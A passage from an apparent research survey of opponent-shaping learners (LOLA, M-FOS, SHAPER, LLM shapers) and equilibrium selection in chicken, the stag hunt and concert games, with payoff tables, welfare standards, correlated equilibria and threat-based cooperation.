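| M-FOS and a naive learner | 0.97 | −1.03 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.94 | 0.87 |
| M-FOS and M-MAML | 0.86 | −1.08 |
| LOLA and a naive learner | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| LOLA and M-MAML | 0.40 | −0.42 |
| M-MAML and a naive learner | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Two naive learners | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two M-MAML learners | −0.15 | −0.15 |
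| Two LOLA learners | −85.96 | −85.96 |

A single M-FOS agent gets almost the highest possible payoff against a naive learner, but LOLA does nearly as well. Planning further ahead helps little here because a naive learner in chicken yields to simple pressure.

The two players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome except a crash, where they add up to −200, so the table also shows how often each pair crashed. Two LOLA learners crashed about 86% of the time. According to Lu and colleagues, LOLA goes straight with high probability after a single update against most random policies, and seems to keep going straight whether or not its opponent swerves.

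This also explains why M-FOS loses to LOLA. M-FOS's first policy is random, and by the time it can choose its second, LOLA is already going straight. The best M-FOS can do then is swerve, and it scores −0.94, hardly better than the naive learner's −0.97.

The result reverses if M-FOS may also choose its first policy, so a head start of one step decides the game. M-FOS then averages 0.5 against LOLA, which gets −1.5. These payoffs would be expected if M-FOS went straight from the start and LOLA yielded from the second step on. LOLA's random first policy goes straight half the time on average, so M-FOS's expected payoff in the first step is −49.5. It would then get 1 in each of the other 99 steps, for an average of 0.495. The same calculation gives LOLA an average of −1.495.

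Suppose two principals each choose between LOLA and M-FOS with a random start, and M-FOS has already trained against whichever algorithm it will face. If both choose M-FOS, each gets −0.01. If only one chooses LOLA, that principal gets 0.87 and the other gets −0.94. If both choose LOLA, each gets −85.96. This choice is another game of chicken, in which choosing LOLA corresponds to going straight.

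If M-FOS learned its starting policy, it would beat LOLA, and that temptation would disappear. But Lu and colleagues report results for this variant only against LOLA. If two M-FOS agents both chose their starting policies, each would have a reason to open by going straight, and a single crash lowers a player's average payoff over 100 steps by about 1.

### Two M-FOS agents and their shared schedule

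The average of −0.01 for two M-FOS agents shows that they almost never crashed, but not that they both swerved. If one of them had yielded in every episode, their average would also have been close to zero. Each player would also expect −0.01 in the mixed equilibrium, where each goes straight 1% of the time. Two naive learners did as well on average, so M-FOS's success in self-play in this game consists of avoiding the damage that two LOLA learners do to each other.

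Lu and colleagues needed a training schedule to get this result, because two M-FOS agents that learn only against each other are unstable, and where they end up depends heavily on where they start. The schedule varies λ, the probability that an M-FOS agent's next partner is a naive learner instead of another M-FOS agent. They started with λ = 1, so that the agent first learned a good response to naive learners, then lowered λ to 0 slowly enough for the agent to stay close to its best response throughout.

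The idea comes from the tracing procedure, Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 method for selecting an equilibrium. All players start from the same belief about how a rational player would behave, then repeatedly adjust their strategies to each other. In M-FOS, the naive learner takes the place of that shared belief.

In chicken, this schedule starts with agents that would crash into each other, because training only against naive learners has taught them to go straight. If an agent can't tell its partners apart and other M-FOS agents always go straight, then going straight instead of yielding gains it 2 against a naive learner and loses it 99 against another M-FOS agent. By this rough calculation, it should yield once more than about 2% of its partners are M-FOS agents. A real M-FOS agent sees its partner's last policy and can respond to each kind of partner differently, so it might keep going straight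 for longer.

Both agents reach this point together because they follow the same schedule. Nothing prevents a principal who expects the other side to follow it from stopping training at λ = 1 and submitting an agent that has only learned to push. An opponent that had learned to back off might then yield to that agent. Lu and colleagues show that a shared procedure can avoid the crash, but they report no games between M-FOS agents that trained separately, so it remains unknown whether agents from two independent developers would avoid it.

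The Cooperative AI Foundation's article, written with comments from several of M-FOS's developers, recognises part of this problem. It notes that nobody can usually enforce which learning algorithm a co-player uses, and proposes M-FOS as a candidate industry standard for cases where someone can. It also leaves open whether two M-FOS agents can learn a bad equilibrium. A standard for chicken would have to cover the training schedule and the starting policy as well as the algorithm.

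The same article suggests that weaker players could resist an exploitative shaper by accepting a lower payoff to punish it, as some people do in experiments. In chicken, the only way to punish it is to keep crashing. An M-FOS agent that met such opponents during training might learn to be less aggressive, but the naive learners in the M-FOS experiments never did this.

### Reasoning one level deeper

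A learner can also look further ahead by modeling its opponent's reasoning. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019) built a series of Q-learners that do this in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*. A level-0 learner ignores its opponent. A level-1 learner counts how often the opponent has chosen each action and replies to those frequencies. A level-2 learner assumes that its opponent is at level 1, estimates what that opponent has learned about its own payoffs, and replies to the action it predicts.

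In the revised version of the paper, Gallego and colleagues include tests in repeated chicken against two opponents from other research groups. Each player gets 0 if both swerve and −4 if they crash. If only one goes straight, that player gets 1 and the other gets −2. WoLF-PHC, from 2001, adapts to the other player and learns faster when it is losing. LOQA, from 2024, is a shaper like LOLA, but it treats its opponent as a Q-learner and estimates the opponent's payoffs from play instead of needing the opponent's parameters.

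| Learner | Against WoLF-PHC | Against LOQA |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Yields | Yields |
| Level 2 | Wins | Both crash |

A level-1 learner loses to WoLF-PHC, but a level-2 learner wins. The level-2 learner predicts that its opponent will adapt, so it doesn't yield and waits for WoLF-PHC to do so.

The same expectation hurts the level-2 learner against LOQA. An opponent that tracked frequencies would swerve after the learner had gone straight many times, so the learner keeps predicting a swerve. LOQA keeps expecting the learner to concede, so both go straight and get −4 per round, while the simpler learners that gave way to LOQA got −2. Gallego and colleagues found the same pattern with POLA in place of LOQA. These tests are closer than M-FOS's self-play to play between independently built agents, because the two sides use different methods and have no shared schedule.

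Another learner did better by considering several models of its opponent at once. It counts how often each model correctly predicts the opponent's move and gives more weight to those with better records. It recognised that LOQA would not back down and yielded, receiving −2, the most it could get. This corrects a fault shared by LOLA and the level-2 learner, because failed predictions now reduce a model's weight. However, like S++ against a Bully, this learner rewards an opponent for refusing to yield.

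Going up another level doesn't always help either. Gallego and colleagues also tested their learners in a zero-sum game similar to matching pennies, where one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. A level-3 learner beat a level-2 learner but failed to exploit a level-1 learner, because it overestimated its opponent's foresight. Two level-2 learners ended up choosing each action half the time, for an average payoff of zero. Because two players can't both lose in a zero-sum game, this result is weak evidence of how two equally sophisticated learners would do in chicken.

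### Several shapers and a naive learner

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi et al., 2023) extended shaping to groups of three to five players. It used SHAPER, a successor to M-FOS that combines M-FOS's two layers in a single neural network with a memory. The naive players updated after each 100-round episode. The shapers kept their parameters fixed for 1,000 episodes, and an evolutionary method then selected the shapers that had done best.

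One of the four games, Snowdrift, is a version of chicken for more than two players. Snow blocks a road, and each player can shovel or leave the work to others. Those who shovel split a fixed amount of work, and everyone benefits once the road is clear. If nobody shovels, everyone gets a low payoff, so a player who expects no help does best by shoveling alone.

In Snowdrift, joint welfare was higher when more of the players were shapers. Souly and colleagues explain that additional shapers made it easier to exploit the naive learners and helped determine which of them would shovel. Joint welfare does not reflect how unequally the players share the work. Since the cost of shovelling is fixed, joint welfare is the same whether everyone shovels or one naive learner does it all.

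In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. It fell when shapers were the majority, because they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. The other two games, a stag hunt and a tragedy of the commons, reward cooperation only if enough players join in. More shapers did not raise welfare in these games, although in the three-player versions two shapers coordinated, with one cooperating and the other defecting.

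The Snowdrift result is encouraging for games with several shapers, but its explanation relies on a naive learner that can give way to all of them at once. There is no such learner in chicken between two principals, where both players are shapers, so whichever one gives way has to be a shaper.

The shapers had also evolved as a team, because selection compared whole groups and a shaper only ever played with members of its own group. Two shapers that both refused to clear the snow would have done badly together and been eliminated. An outsider from another group would not have been selected for how well it played with these shapers.

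### A language model as the shaper

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether a language model can learn to shape another one. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and were trained further as they played. The prompt described the game and gave the outcome of the last round, and the model answered S to swerve or G to go straight. Each player got 2 if both swerved and −5 if they crashed. If only one went straight, that player got 3 and the other got 1.

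Each episode lasted 20 rounds. The naive learner updated after every episode, treating its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained the shaper with their own method, ShapeLLM, which updated it only after each trial of five episodes. The shaper therefore learned from payoffs that included the effects of its opponent's updates. Its prompt also contained a running count of each outcome during the trial. After training, each pair played 100 more games.

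| Pair | First player's average payoff | Second player's average payoff | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 2.00 | 2.00 | 10 |
| Shaper and naive learner | 2.98 | 1.01 | 5 |

The average payoff for naive pairs equals the payoff for mutual swerving, but every run ended with one player swerving and the other going straight. The average is consistent with each player winning five runs.

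When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper won every time. Early in training, it sharply reduced how often it swerved, which forced the naive learner to yield. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper had to keep up some cooperation for a while so that its opponent would keep cooperating, and only later reduced it further. The calculations for LOLA showed the same difference between the two games.

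The shaper also won against naive learners that initially swerved at different rates. Garcia Segura and colleagues varied these rates by changing the letters that stood for the two actions, since the untrained model chooses some letters more often than others. The shaper averaged 3.00, 2.99 and 2.95 against opponents that initially swerved about 75%, 50% and 25% of the time, respectively.

For naive learners, the same letters could decide who yielded. In one test, both players were naive, and one also saw a count of the outcomes so far in the episode. That player won four out of five runs, but it had started with an advantage, because in 40% of the early rounds it went straight while its opponent swerved. When Garcia Segura and colleagues reversed this initial bias by giving the opponent N and M in place of S and G, the player with the extra information lost every run, 1.00 to 3.00. An irrelevant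 preference for certain letters decided who won, as small differences in starting parameters did between Hutter's naive learners.

Garcia Segura and colleagues paired naive learners with each other and a shaper with a naive learner, but not two shapers. Since a shaper learns from the payoffs it receives, two shapers trained together might learn that pushing fails, as M-FOS agents seem to. Two shapers that had each trained only against naive learners would be more worrying. Both would tend to go straight, and neither would have had much reason to learn what to do when the opponent never yields. The counts in their prompts would record the growing number of crashes, but whether the models would respond to them is an open question.

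In a stag hunt, where both players prefer the same equilibrium, the shaper raised both players' payoffs from 1.30 to 3.96, so shaping can also help the opponent when the players' interests agree. These results all come from one small model that could only choose between two letters. Larger models that can also talk to each other may behave differently.

### Leaders who dislike losses

Players who particularly dislike losses might avoid crashing, since a crash is a large loss. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated such players in chicken and six other games. They modelled people with prospect theory, from behavioural economics, in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than gains. No people or language models took part. In chicken, both players got 0 if they both swerved and −10 if they crashed.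 If only one went straight, that player got 1 and the other got −1.

The simulations included three types of player. The first was an ordinary Q-learner, which represented an AI system. The second was a Q-learner that chose its actions according to prospect theory. The third, the "aware" player, knew the payoffs, did not learn, and was in effect a Bully with loss aversion.

A single aware player beat both kinds of learner, but two aware players crashed in every round. Loss aversion made no difference, because an aware player assumes its opponent will give the best reply, and so compares only going straight while the opponent swerves with swerving while the opponent goes straight. It would take the crash payoff of −10 into account only if it considered that the opponent might not give the best reply.

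Loss aversion does matter to a player that takes the possibility of a crash into account. With a reference point of zero and the standard parameter values that Waldner and colleagues used, a loss of 1 counts as −2.25 and a loss of 10 as about −17. Ignoring prospect theory's probability weighting, such a player prefers going straight only if the opponent goes straight less than about 6% of the time, compared with 10% for an ordinary player. The loss-averse learner should therefore be somewhat easier to force into swerving.

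Waldner and colleagues found no clear overall advantage for the ordinary learner over the loss-averse one in simulations. When players had no memory of earlier rounds, most pairs settled into one player yielding to the other, and the loss-averse learner did better than the ordinary one under two of the three rules for setting its reference point.

When learners could remember the last two rounds, some pairs mixed their actions, with each swerving around 60% or 80% of the time. Two players who each swerved independently 60% of the time would crash in 16% of rounds and average a payoff of −1.6. But under two of the reference rules, the learners' average payoffs were close to zero. They may have used their memory to avoid going straight in the same round, which neither a memoryless learner nor an aware player could do.

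## Learners that aim at an agreed equilibrium

A shaper steers its opponent towards the outcome with the highest payoff for the shaper. Two players could also use shaping to reach an equilibrium they had agreed on beforehand. This works in games where both prefer the same equilibrium. In chicken, each player prefers a different one, so they would first need a rule or standard for choosing between them.

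### Reaching an equilibrium that both players prefer

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing. The players are in equilibrium if both hunt stag or if both hunt hare. Both prefer the first equilibrium, but naive learners often end up hunting hare, because hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does so more than three quarters of the time.

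Each stable equilibrium has a basin, the set of starting points from which learning converges to it. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, asked how often learning enters the basin of a target equilibrium and whether opponent-aware updates make this more likely. They used Meta-MAPG, a 2021 method that looks several updates ahead and adds two corrections to the naive gradient. The own-learning correction accounts for how a player's current policy affects its own later updates. The peer-learning correction accounts for how that policy affects the other player's later updates, as LOLA's shaping term does for a single update.

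At an equilibrium where the naive gradient is zero, the own-learning correction is also zero, but the peer-learning correction usually isn't, so it can change which starting points lead to that equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues tested each correction separately, in 100 runs per game. The table gives the share of runs that ended in cooperation.

| Method | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
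|---|---|---|
| Naive gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning correction | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning correction | 42% | 32% |
| With both | 42% | 37% |

On a grid of 441 starting points in the stag hunt, naive learners came to cooperate from 27.0% of the points, and Meta-MAPG learners from 42.6%. Larger steps don't explain the difference, because naive learners that took steps as large as Meta-MAPG's still cooperated from only 27.2% of the points.

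The peer-learning correction helps only under what Shcherbinin and colleagues call an alignment condition. Near the target, naive learning pulls the players back with some strength μ. The correction strengthens this pull if, after a small displacement in any direction, it changes in a way that points back towards the target. Let μ_M be the strength of this extra pull, λ the weight on the correction, and L a measure of how sharply the combined pull varies. For small λ, the region in which their proof guarantees convergence has a radius of

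(μ + λμ_M) / 2L,

which is larger than without the correction if μ_M is positive.

They compared the direction of the first correction in the stag hunt with the direction towards mutual stag hunting, instead of measuring μ_M. The cosine of the angle between the two directions averaged 0.83, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The correction made 72 of the 441 starting points lead to mutual stag hunting when they otherwise would not have, and it had the opposite effect on none.

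The correction doesn't vanish at the target, so it also pushes the players slightly away from it. Two LOLA learners leave the line of equilibria in the tandem game for the same reason. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose a "shape-then-cool" schedule, which applies the correction at first and then reduces it to zero. If the players have entered the basin by then, naive learning brings them to the target. In 80 stag hunt runs, this schedule succeeded 42.5% of the time, compared with 41.25% when the correction stayed on and 31.25% without it. Reducing the correction to zero therefore didn't lower the success rate, but the experiment doesn't show that it was necessary.

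The evidence from neural networks is much weaker. In a cooperative cooking game, learners with only the peer-learning correction had the highest average score, but one of the 25 runs accounted for nearly all of it. Learners with the shape-then-cool schedule did not learn the task in any run.

### Why chicken gives the method no target

Shcherbinin and colleagues choose the target equilibrium by an outside criterion, such as the highest total payoff, or payoff dominance, which favours an equilibrium that is better for everyone. In one-shot chicken, neither criterion favours one pure equilibrium over the other. The mixed equilibrium has a higher total payoff, but it is unstable, so it can't serve as a target.

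If either pure equilibrium counts as a success, naive learners succeed from almost every starting point, and shaping can only reduce their success rate. With η = 0.02, for example, two LOLA learners succeed from only a quarter of starting points.

Suppose instead that the target is for A to go straight and B to swerve. The line on which both players are equally likely to go straight separates the basins of the two pure equilibria, as *A dynamical view of different solution paradigms in two-person symmetric games* (2015) shows for naive dynamics. A correction can enlarge one basin only by pushing players across this line. But two identical learners on the line calculate identical corrections, so they move along it together. When both go straight half the time, the correction points directly toward the crash, where both always go straight, and at a right angle to the direction of either pure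 equilibrium.

The stag hunt is also symmetric, but its shaping term pushes both players towards hunting stag, which is the better equilibrium for both. This is because A gains if B hunts stag, and B is more inclined to hunt stag if A does, and the same holds with the roles reversed. In chicken, the same term pushes both players towards going straight, and both going straight is not an equilibrium.

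Shaping can still select an equilibrium in chicken if only one player does it, since a LOLA learner with a high enough η always beats a naive learner. Two principals could agree on this arrangement, but they would have to settle who gets the shaper, and that principal would receive 40 while the other received 0.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues note that threats can make mutual swerving an equilibrium in repeated chicken, which gives the players a target both might accept. The prisoner's dilemma result suggests that peer-learning corrections can help players find such an equilibrium, but in chicken the same corrections also reward pressuring the other player to swerve. Shcherbinin and colleagues did not test chicken or any other game in which the players prefer different equilibria. They also point out that payoff dominance, welfare, fairness and robustness can conflict, and they leave the choice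 among them open.

### Letting the less satisfied player move on

A learning process can also favour some equilibria without anyone naming a target. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) describes a process in which the players' readiness to experiment determines the outcome.

Each player holds a belief about how often the other takes each action, and plays close to the best reply for a long block of rounds. After a block, the player may test whether the other's actual moves fit the belief. If they don't, the player draws a new belief at random. If they do, the player usually keeps the belief, but still replaces it with a probability of

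ξ^f(u).

Here u is the payoff the player expects, f is an increasing function with positive values, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. A player who expects a low payoff is therefore more likely to try something new.

Yang and Wu prove that as ξ approaches zero, the players spend almost all their time at approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest value of f(u) among the players. The least satisfied player is the most likely to upset an equilibrium, so the equilibria that last longest are those that treat that player best. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4 and 3, this selects mutual stag hunting.

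Yang and Wu don't discuss chicken, but their theorem applies to it. Hutter's payoffs can be negative, so let f(u) = u + 31 for both players. At either pure equilibrium, the player who yields gets 0, so the lower of the two players' f values is 31. At the mixed equilibrium, both players expect 22.5, so both values are 53.5. The process therefore selects the mixed equilibrium. With ξ = 0.8, a player who always yields gives up its belief about once in every 1,000 tests that it passes, compared with about once in 150,000 for a player at the mixed equilibrium.

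This holds for any symmetric game of chicken in which both players use the same f. At the mixed equilibrium, a player expects the same payoff from either action. Swerving earns an average of the payoffs for mutual swerving and for yielding, which is always more than the payoff for yielding alone. Gradient learners, by contrast, leave the mixed equilibrium after the smallest disturbance. The mixed equilibrium is fair, but the players still crash in one round out of 16.

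A player can turn this process in its own favour by being harder to satisfy, that is, by having a lower f. Suppose A divides its f by ten and B doesn't. A's value is then the lowest at every equilibrium: 7.1 if A goes straight and B swerves, 5.35 at the mixed equilibrium and 3.1 if A yields. The process therefore selects the equilibrium in which A gets 40. In Yang and Wu's own example, two people want to go out together but one prefers opera and the other football. Lowering one person's f by 0.1 is enough to select that person's favourite. Chicken takes a larger difference because the player who would have to yield does much better at the mixed equilibrium.

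If B also divides its f by ten, the process selects the mixed equilibrium again. But at ξ = 0.8, each player would then give up its belief after about 30% of the tests it passes. The players would often be acting on beliefs that don't match, and Yang and Wu's theorem gives no guarantee unless ξ is much smaller. Two restless players also lose something by competing, but they do less damage than two Bullies.

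### The choice of algorithm as a game

A principal who sets f in this process, or who picks LOLA over SOS, is choosing how an agent will learn. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) formalizes this choice. The agents play a base game, while the principals play a learning game in which they simultaneously submit learning algorithms and receive the average payoffs their agents earn. A learning equilibrium is a pair of algorithms where neither principal would gain by switching if the other did not.

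Two SOS learners converge in the tandem game, but either principal would gain by submitting LOLA instead, so convergence to an equilibrium of the base game does not guarantee a learning equilibrium. A learning game also usually has several learning equilibria, so principals who choose their learners independently can end up with a bad combination. Clifton and Riché therefore want the principals to coordinate on a welfare function, a formula that rates outcomes for the players as a group. The simplest adds up their payoffs.

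Their algorithm, learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), learns the policies that maximise the welfare function and plays its own part. It also learns a policy that minimises the opponent's payoff, and plays it for one episode after detecting a defection. Since it sees only the opponent's actions, it must infer whether the opponent is cooperating. It fits two models to those actions, one of an agent learning to maximise welfare and one of an agent that could be learning anything. If the cooperative model fits clearly worse, L-TFT punishes the opponent. It also announces the punishment, and another L-TFT agent doesn't retaliate while it is being punished. This avoids the long exchanges of punishment that a single mistake can start between two Godfathers.

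Clifton and Riché tested L-TFT in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in Coin Game, where two players on a grid can take their own coins or each other's. Pairs of L-TFT agents learned to cooperate in both. An agent that could simulate the test, and defected only when it expected to escape punishment, also ended up cooperating. Against a purely selfish learner, L-TFT kept punishing its opponent and got low payoffs itself.

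The strictness of the test is a strategic choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per round, two agents with the strictest test averaged −1.28 and −1.20 over 4,000 rounds, and two with the most lenient test averaged −1.11 each. But against an exploiter, L-TFT with the most lenient test earned −1.41 while the exploiter earned −0.98. Over longer games, every pairing of L-TFT with itself or with an exploiter converged to mutual cooperation.

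In chicken with Hutter's payoffs, an L-TFT agent would aim for mutual swerving, which has the highest total payoff, and punish by going straight. It would in effect learn to play like Godfather and share Godfather's weakness against a Bully.

### Two reasonable standards

Clifton and Riché leave open which welfare function the principals should use. The choice hardly matters in Hutter's version of repeated chicken, where mutual swerving has the highest total payoff, the highest payoff for the worse-off player and the highest product of the two payoffs. It can matter in other versions. With the payoffs of Lu and colleagues, the total is zero whether one or both players swerve, so a principal who looks only at the total has no reason to prefer mutual swerving.

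Real conflicts are rarely symmetric, and in asymmetric ones, reasonable standards can favour different outcomes. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this normative disagreement and illustrate it with two people who want to go to a concert together, either Bach or Stravinsky.

| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
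| **A chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach has the higher total payoff, 5 against 4. Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, who gets 2 instead of 1. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss that both players can see gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the payoffs. Each outcome is therefore best by some reasonable criterion, so a principal can insist on its favourite without seeming unreasonable.

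As in chicken, each player has a favourite equilibrium, and both get nothing if both insist on their favourite. Unlike in chicken, both also get nothing if both give way, and neither can gain by departing from a settled outcome.

Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents with LOLA or amTFT, then let agents from separate pairs play each other. amTFT, a relative of L-TFT, learns to cooperate according to a given welfare function and punishes opponents that depart from it. Agents from separate pairs usually cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in Coin Game, but often failed to in the repeated concert game. Some pairs of LOLA learners had settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky, and an agent from one kind of pair couldn't adjust to an agent from the other.

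LOLA has no explicit standard of welfare. Stastny and colleagues say that separately trained LOLA learners would also fail in a symmetric concert game, even though the same coin toss is best by every impartial standard.

The other new environment is a version of Coin Game with two kinds of coin. The players can take a Cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, and one of them benefits from it more than the other. A Disagreement coin goes to a single player. The total payoff is highest if they take only Cooperation coins. Under a standard that also penalises inequality, the player who benefits less can take a Disagreement coin now and then.

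The table gives the scores of pairs of separately trained amTFT agents. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two standards, and 0 means cooperation broke down.

| First player's standard | Second player: total | Second player: equality | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

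Agents with different standards scored 0.12 when the first player followed the total and the second followed equality, but 0.92 with the standards swapped. The likely reason is that the first player benefits more from the Cooperation coins, so in the low-scoring pairing each agent applies the standard that favours itself. The second player then takes some Disagreement coins as its fair share, and the first punishes it for defecting. With the standards swapped, each agent asks for less than the other is willing to give, so neither has a reason to punish. The disagreement is harmful only when each agent demands more than the other will accept, as when both go straight in chicken.

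Agents from different developers can do better together than copies of the same agent. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) compares language models that negotiate with copies of themselves and with other models. When the two sides' goals conflicted most, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini reached a joint efficiency of 79.8%, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Sonnet and 68.2% for two of GPT-5 Mini. The advantage of mixed pairs shrank as the goals became more compatible. These models could talk during the game, while the agents of Stastny and colleagues could only act. Joint efficiency also doesn't measure which side got the better deal, so the result doesn't show how the models would settle a dispute over who yields.

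### Policies that can change their norm

Stastny and colleagues propose "norm-adaptive" agents, which can follow more than one norm. Their version of amTFT takes a set of welfare functions instead of a single one. It starts with one function from the set and picks again at random if the opponent seems to be following a different one. It punishes the opponent only when no function in the set can explain the opponent's behaviour, whereas the original amTFT treated an honest difference of standards as defection.

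If both agents accept the same two functions and pick with equal probability, they match half the time and need two picks on average to match. In the repeated concert game, coordination failed only between agents whose sets shared no function. In the game with two kinds of coin, a flexible second player raised the worst-case score from 0.12 to 0.69, and a flexible first player raised it to 0.91.

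For the method to work, the designers have to list the welfare functions in advance, and the agents have to know each other's payoffs to work out which function the other is following. If a principal can misreport its payoffs, it can make a selfish policy look like a principled one.

### Whether flexibility invites exploitation

An agent that accepts either standard will end up following its opponent's standard if the opponent accepts only one. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge this, but the scores above measure how well the pair did together, so they don't show which agent did worse as a result.

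The concert game makes the cost easy to work out. Suppose A's principal chooses between an agent that insists on the highest total, which means Bach, and an agent that accepts either standard. B's principal chooses between insisting on equality, which means Stravinsky, and accepting either. Two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on each concert. Leaving out the rounds lost before they settle, the average payoffs are:

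| | B insists | B is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **A is flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Both principals rank these payoffs as in chicken, with insisting in place of going straight. The objection is therefore correct that a principal who expects a flexible opponent does better by submitting a stubborn agent. Stastny and colleagues write that replacing a single welfare function with a set that contains it leaves neither player worse off. In this example, that is true against a stubborn opponent, where each player's payoff rises from 0 to 2, but against a flexible opponent A's average payoff falls from 4 to 3.

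Flexible agents still benefit both principals. If each principal could submit only an agent with a single standard, they would fail to match in 5 cases out of 9 in the mixed equilibrium of the concert game, with average payoffs of 1.33 for A and 0.67 for B. With the flexible option, each insists with probability 1/3 in the mixed equilibrium. They then fail to match in 1 case out of 9, and both average payoffs double, to 2.67 and 1.33. In chicken, the option to throw away the steering wheel had the opposite effect.

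An agent can also be partly stubborn. Suppose A's agent picks the total 90% of the time when it picks again, and B's agent still picks each option half the time. They match as quickly as before, but 90% of their matches are on Bach, so A's average payoff rises from 3 to 3.8. If B's agent favours equality just as strongly, neither side gains an advantage, and they need between five and six picks on average to match, instead of two. They get nothing in the concert game until they match.

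Stastny and colleagues show that no choice of policy avoids this tradeoff entirely. Suppose B's agent plays its part in an equilibrium that leads to Stravinsky, where A gets 2. By the definition of equilibrium, no other policy could earn A more against that agent. Likewise, if A's agent plays its part in an equilibrium that leads to Bach, B can get at most 1 against it. When these two agents meet, A and B can therefore average no more than 2 and 1 respectively. They often get far less, since each agent may treat the other's behaviour as a defection and punish it indefinitely. Two flexible agents average 3 and 1.5, which exceeds this limit only because they are not in equilibrium. A stubborn agent can exploit them for the same reason.

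One response is to be flexible only towards other flexible agents, which requires some way to recognise them or a commitment that depends on theirs. Stastny and colleagues also suggest training agents to deliberate together about the principles for choosing an equilibrium. Their framework allows for higher-order norms for resolving disagreements between norms, but principals can disagree about those too. In the concert game, A would rather settle a disagreement by tossing a coin, which gives A an average of 3, while B would rather choose the more equal outcome, which gives B 2 instead of an average of 1.5 from the coin toss.

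## Shared signals, turn-taking and threats

In the concert game, each player could defend a different outcome as fair. Hutter's game of chicken is symmetric, so the obvious standard is to treat both players alike. Three arrangements do this without any crashes. If the players follow a random signal, each gets 26 on average. If they take turns going straight, each gets 20. If both swerve in every round, under a threat against whoever stops swerving, each gets 30.

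### A mediator who gives private advice

Suppose a mediator picks one of three outcomes at random: both swerve, only A goes straight, or only B goes straight. The mediator then tells each player privately what to do. The players are free to ignore this advice, but if neither can gain by ignoring it, the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974, according to Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000).

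Let a be the probability that the mediator picks mutual swerving, and b the probability of each of the other two outcomes, so that a + 2b = 1. If both players follow the advice, each expects a payoff of 30a + 40b = 30 − 20b. The mediator should therefore make b as small as possible while keeping each player willing to swerve when advised to.

A player who hears "swerve" doesn't know what the other player heard. Following the advice contributes 30a to the player's expected payoff, while going straight contributes 40a − 30b. Following is at least as good if a is no more than 3b, so b must be at least 1/5. The best arrangement therefore has both players swerving 60% of the time and each going straight alone 20% of the time.

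| Advice | What the other player does | Payoff from following | Payoff from disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve (80% of the time) | Swerves with probability 3/4 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Go straight (20% of the time) | Always swerves | 40 | 30 |

Each player's average is 0.8 × 22.5 + 0.2 × 40 = 26. A player who hears "swerve" expects the same payoff from obeying as from disobeying. If the mediator instead has both swerve 58% of the time and each go straight alone 21% of the time, disobeying always lowers a player's expected payoff, and the average falls only to 25.8.

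The advice has to be private. If the players could see each other's advice, each would know when both had been told to swerve and could gain 10 by going straight. A public signal such as a traffic light can only switch the players between equilibria of the original game, so if both get the same average payoff, it can't be more than 22.5 each.

*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) gives a general limit on how often such a signal can tell both players to swerve. The limit is 1/(1 + 2L), where L is what a player gains by going straight against a swerver, divided by what the player loses by going straight against someone who also goes straight. Here L is 10/30, which gives 60% again. If each player lost 300 in a crash, both could swerve about 94% of the time, for an average payoff of 29.4. In larger games, linear programming can find correlated equilibria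 (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

### Taking turns

If the game repeats, the players can take turns instead of relying on a mediator. A goes straight in odd rounds, B goes straight in even rounds, and the other player swerves. They play one of the two pure equilibria in each round, so neither can gain by departing from the schedule, even if departures go unpunished. *Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, proves that any sequence of one-round equilibria is also an equilibrium of the repeated game.

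Turn-taking is fair, but each player averages only 20, less than in the mixed equilibrium. The players also still face a small game of chicken over who goes first. With a discount factor of 0.8, the player who starts averages 22.2 and the other 17.8, while with a discount factor of 0.99, the averages are 20.1 and 19.9. The prize in this smaller game is about 20 points once, instead of 40 in every round.

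### A threat that the punisher is happy to carry out

Both players would do even better by swerving in every round. If the game repeats, they can sustain this by threatening that any player who goes straight alone must yield in every later round.

With a discount factor of δ, a player who keeps swerving gets 30/(1 − δ) in total. A player who goes straight gets 40 once and 0 from then on. Swerving is at least as good if

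30/(1 − δ) ≥ 40, so δ ≥ 1/4.

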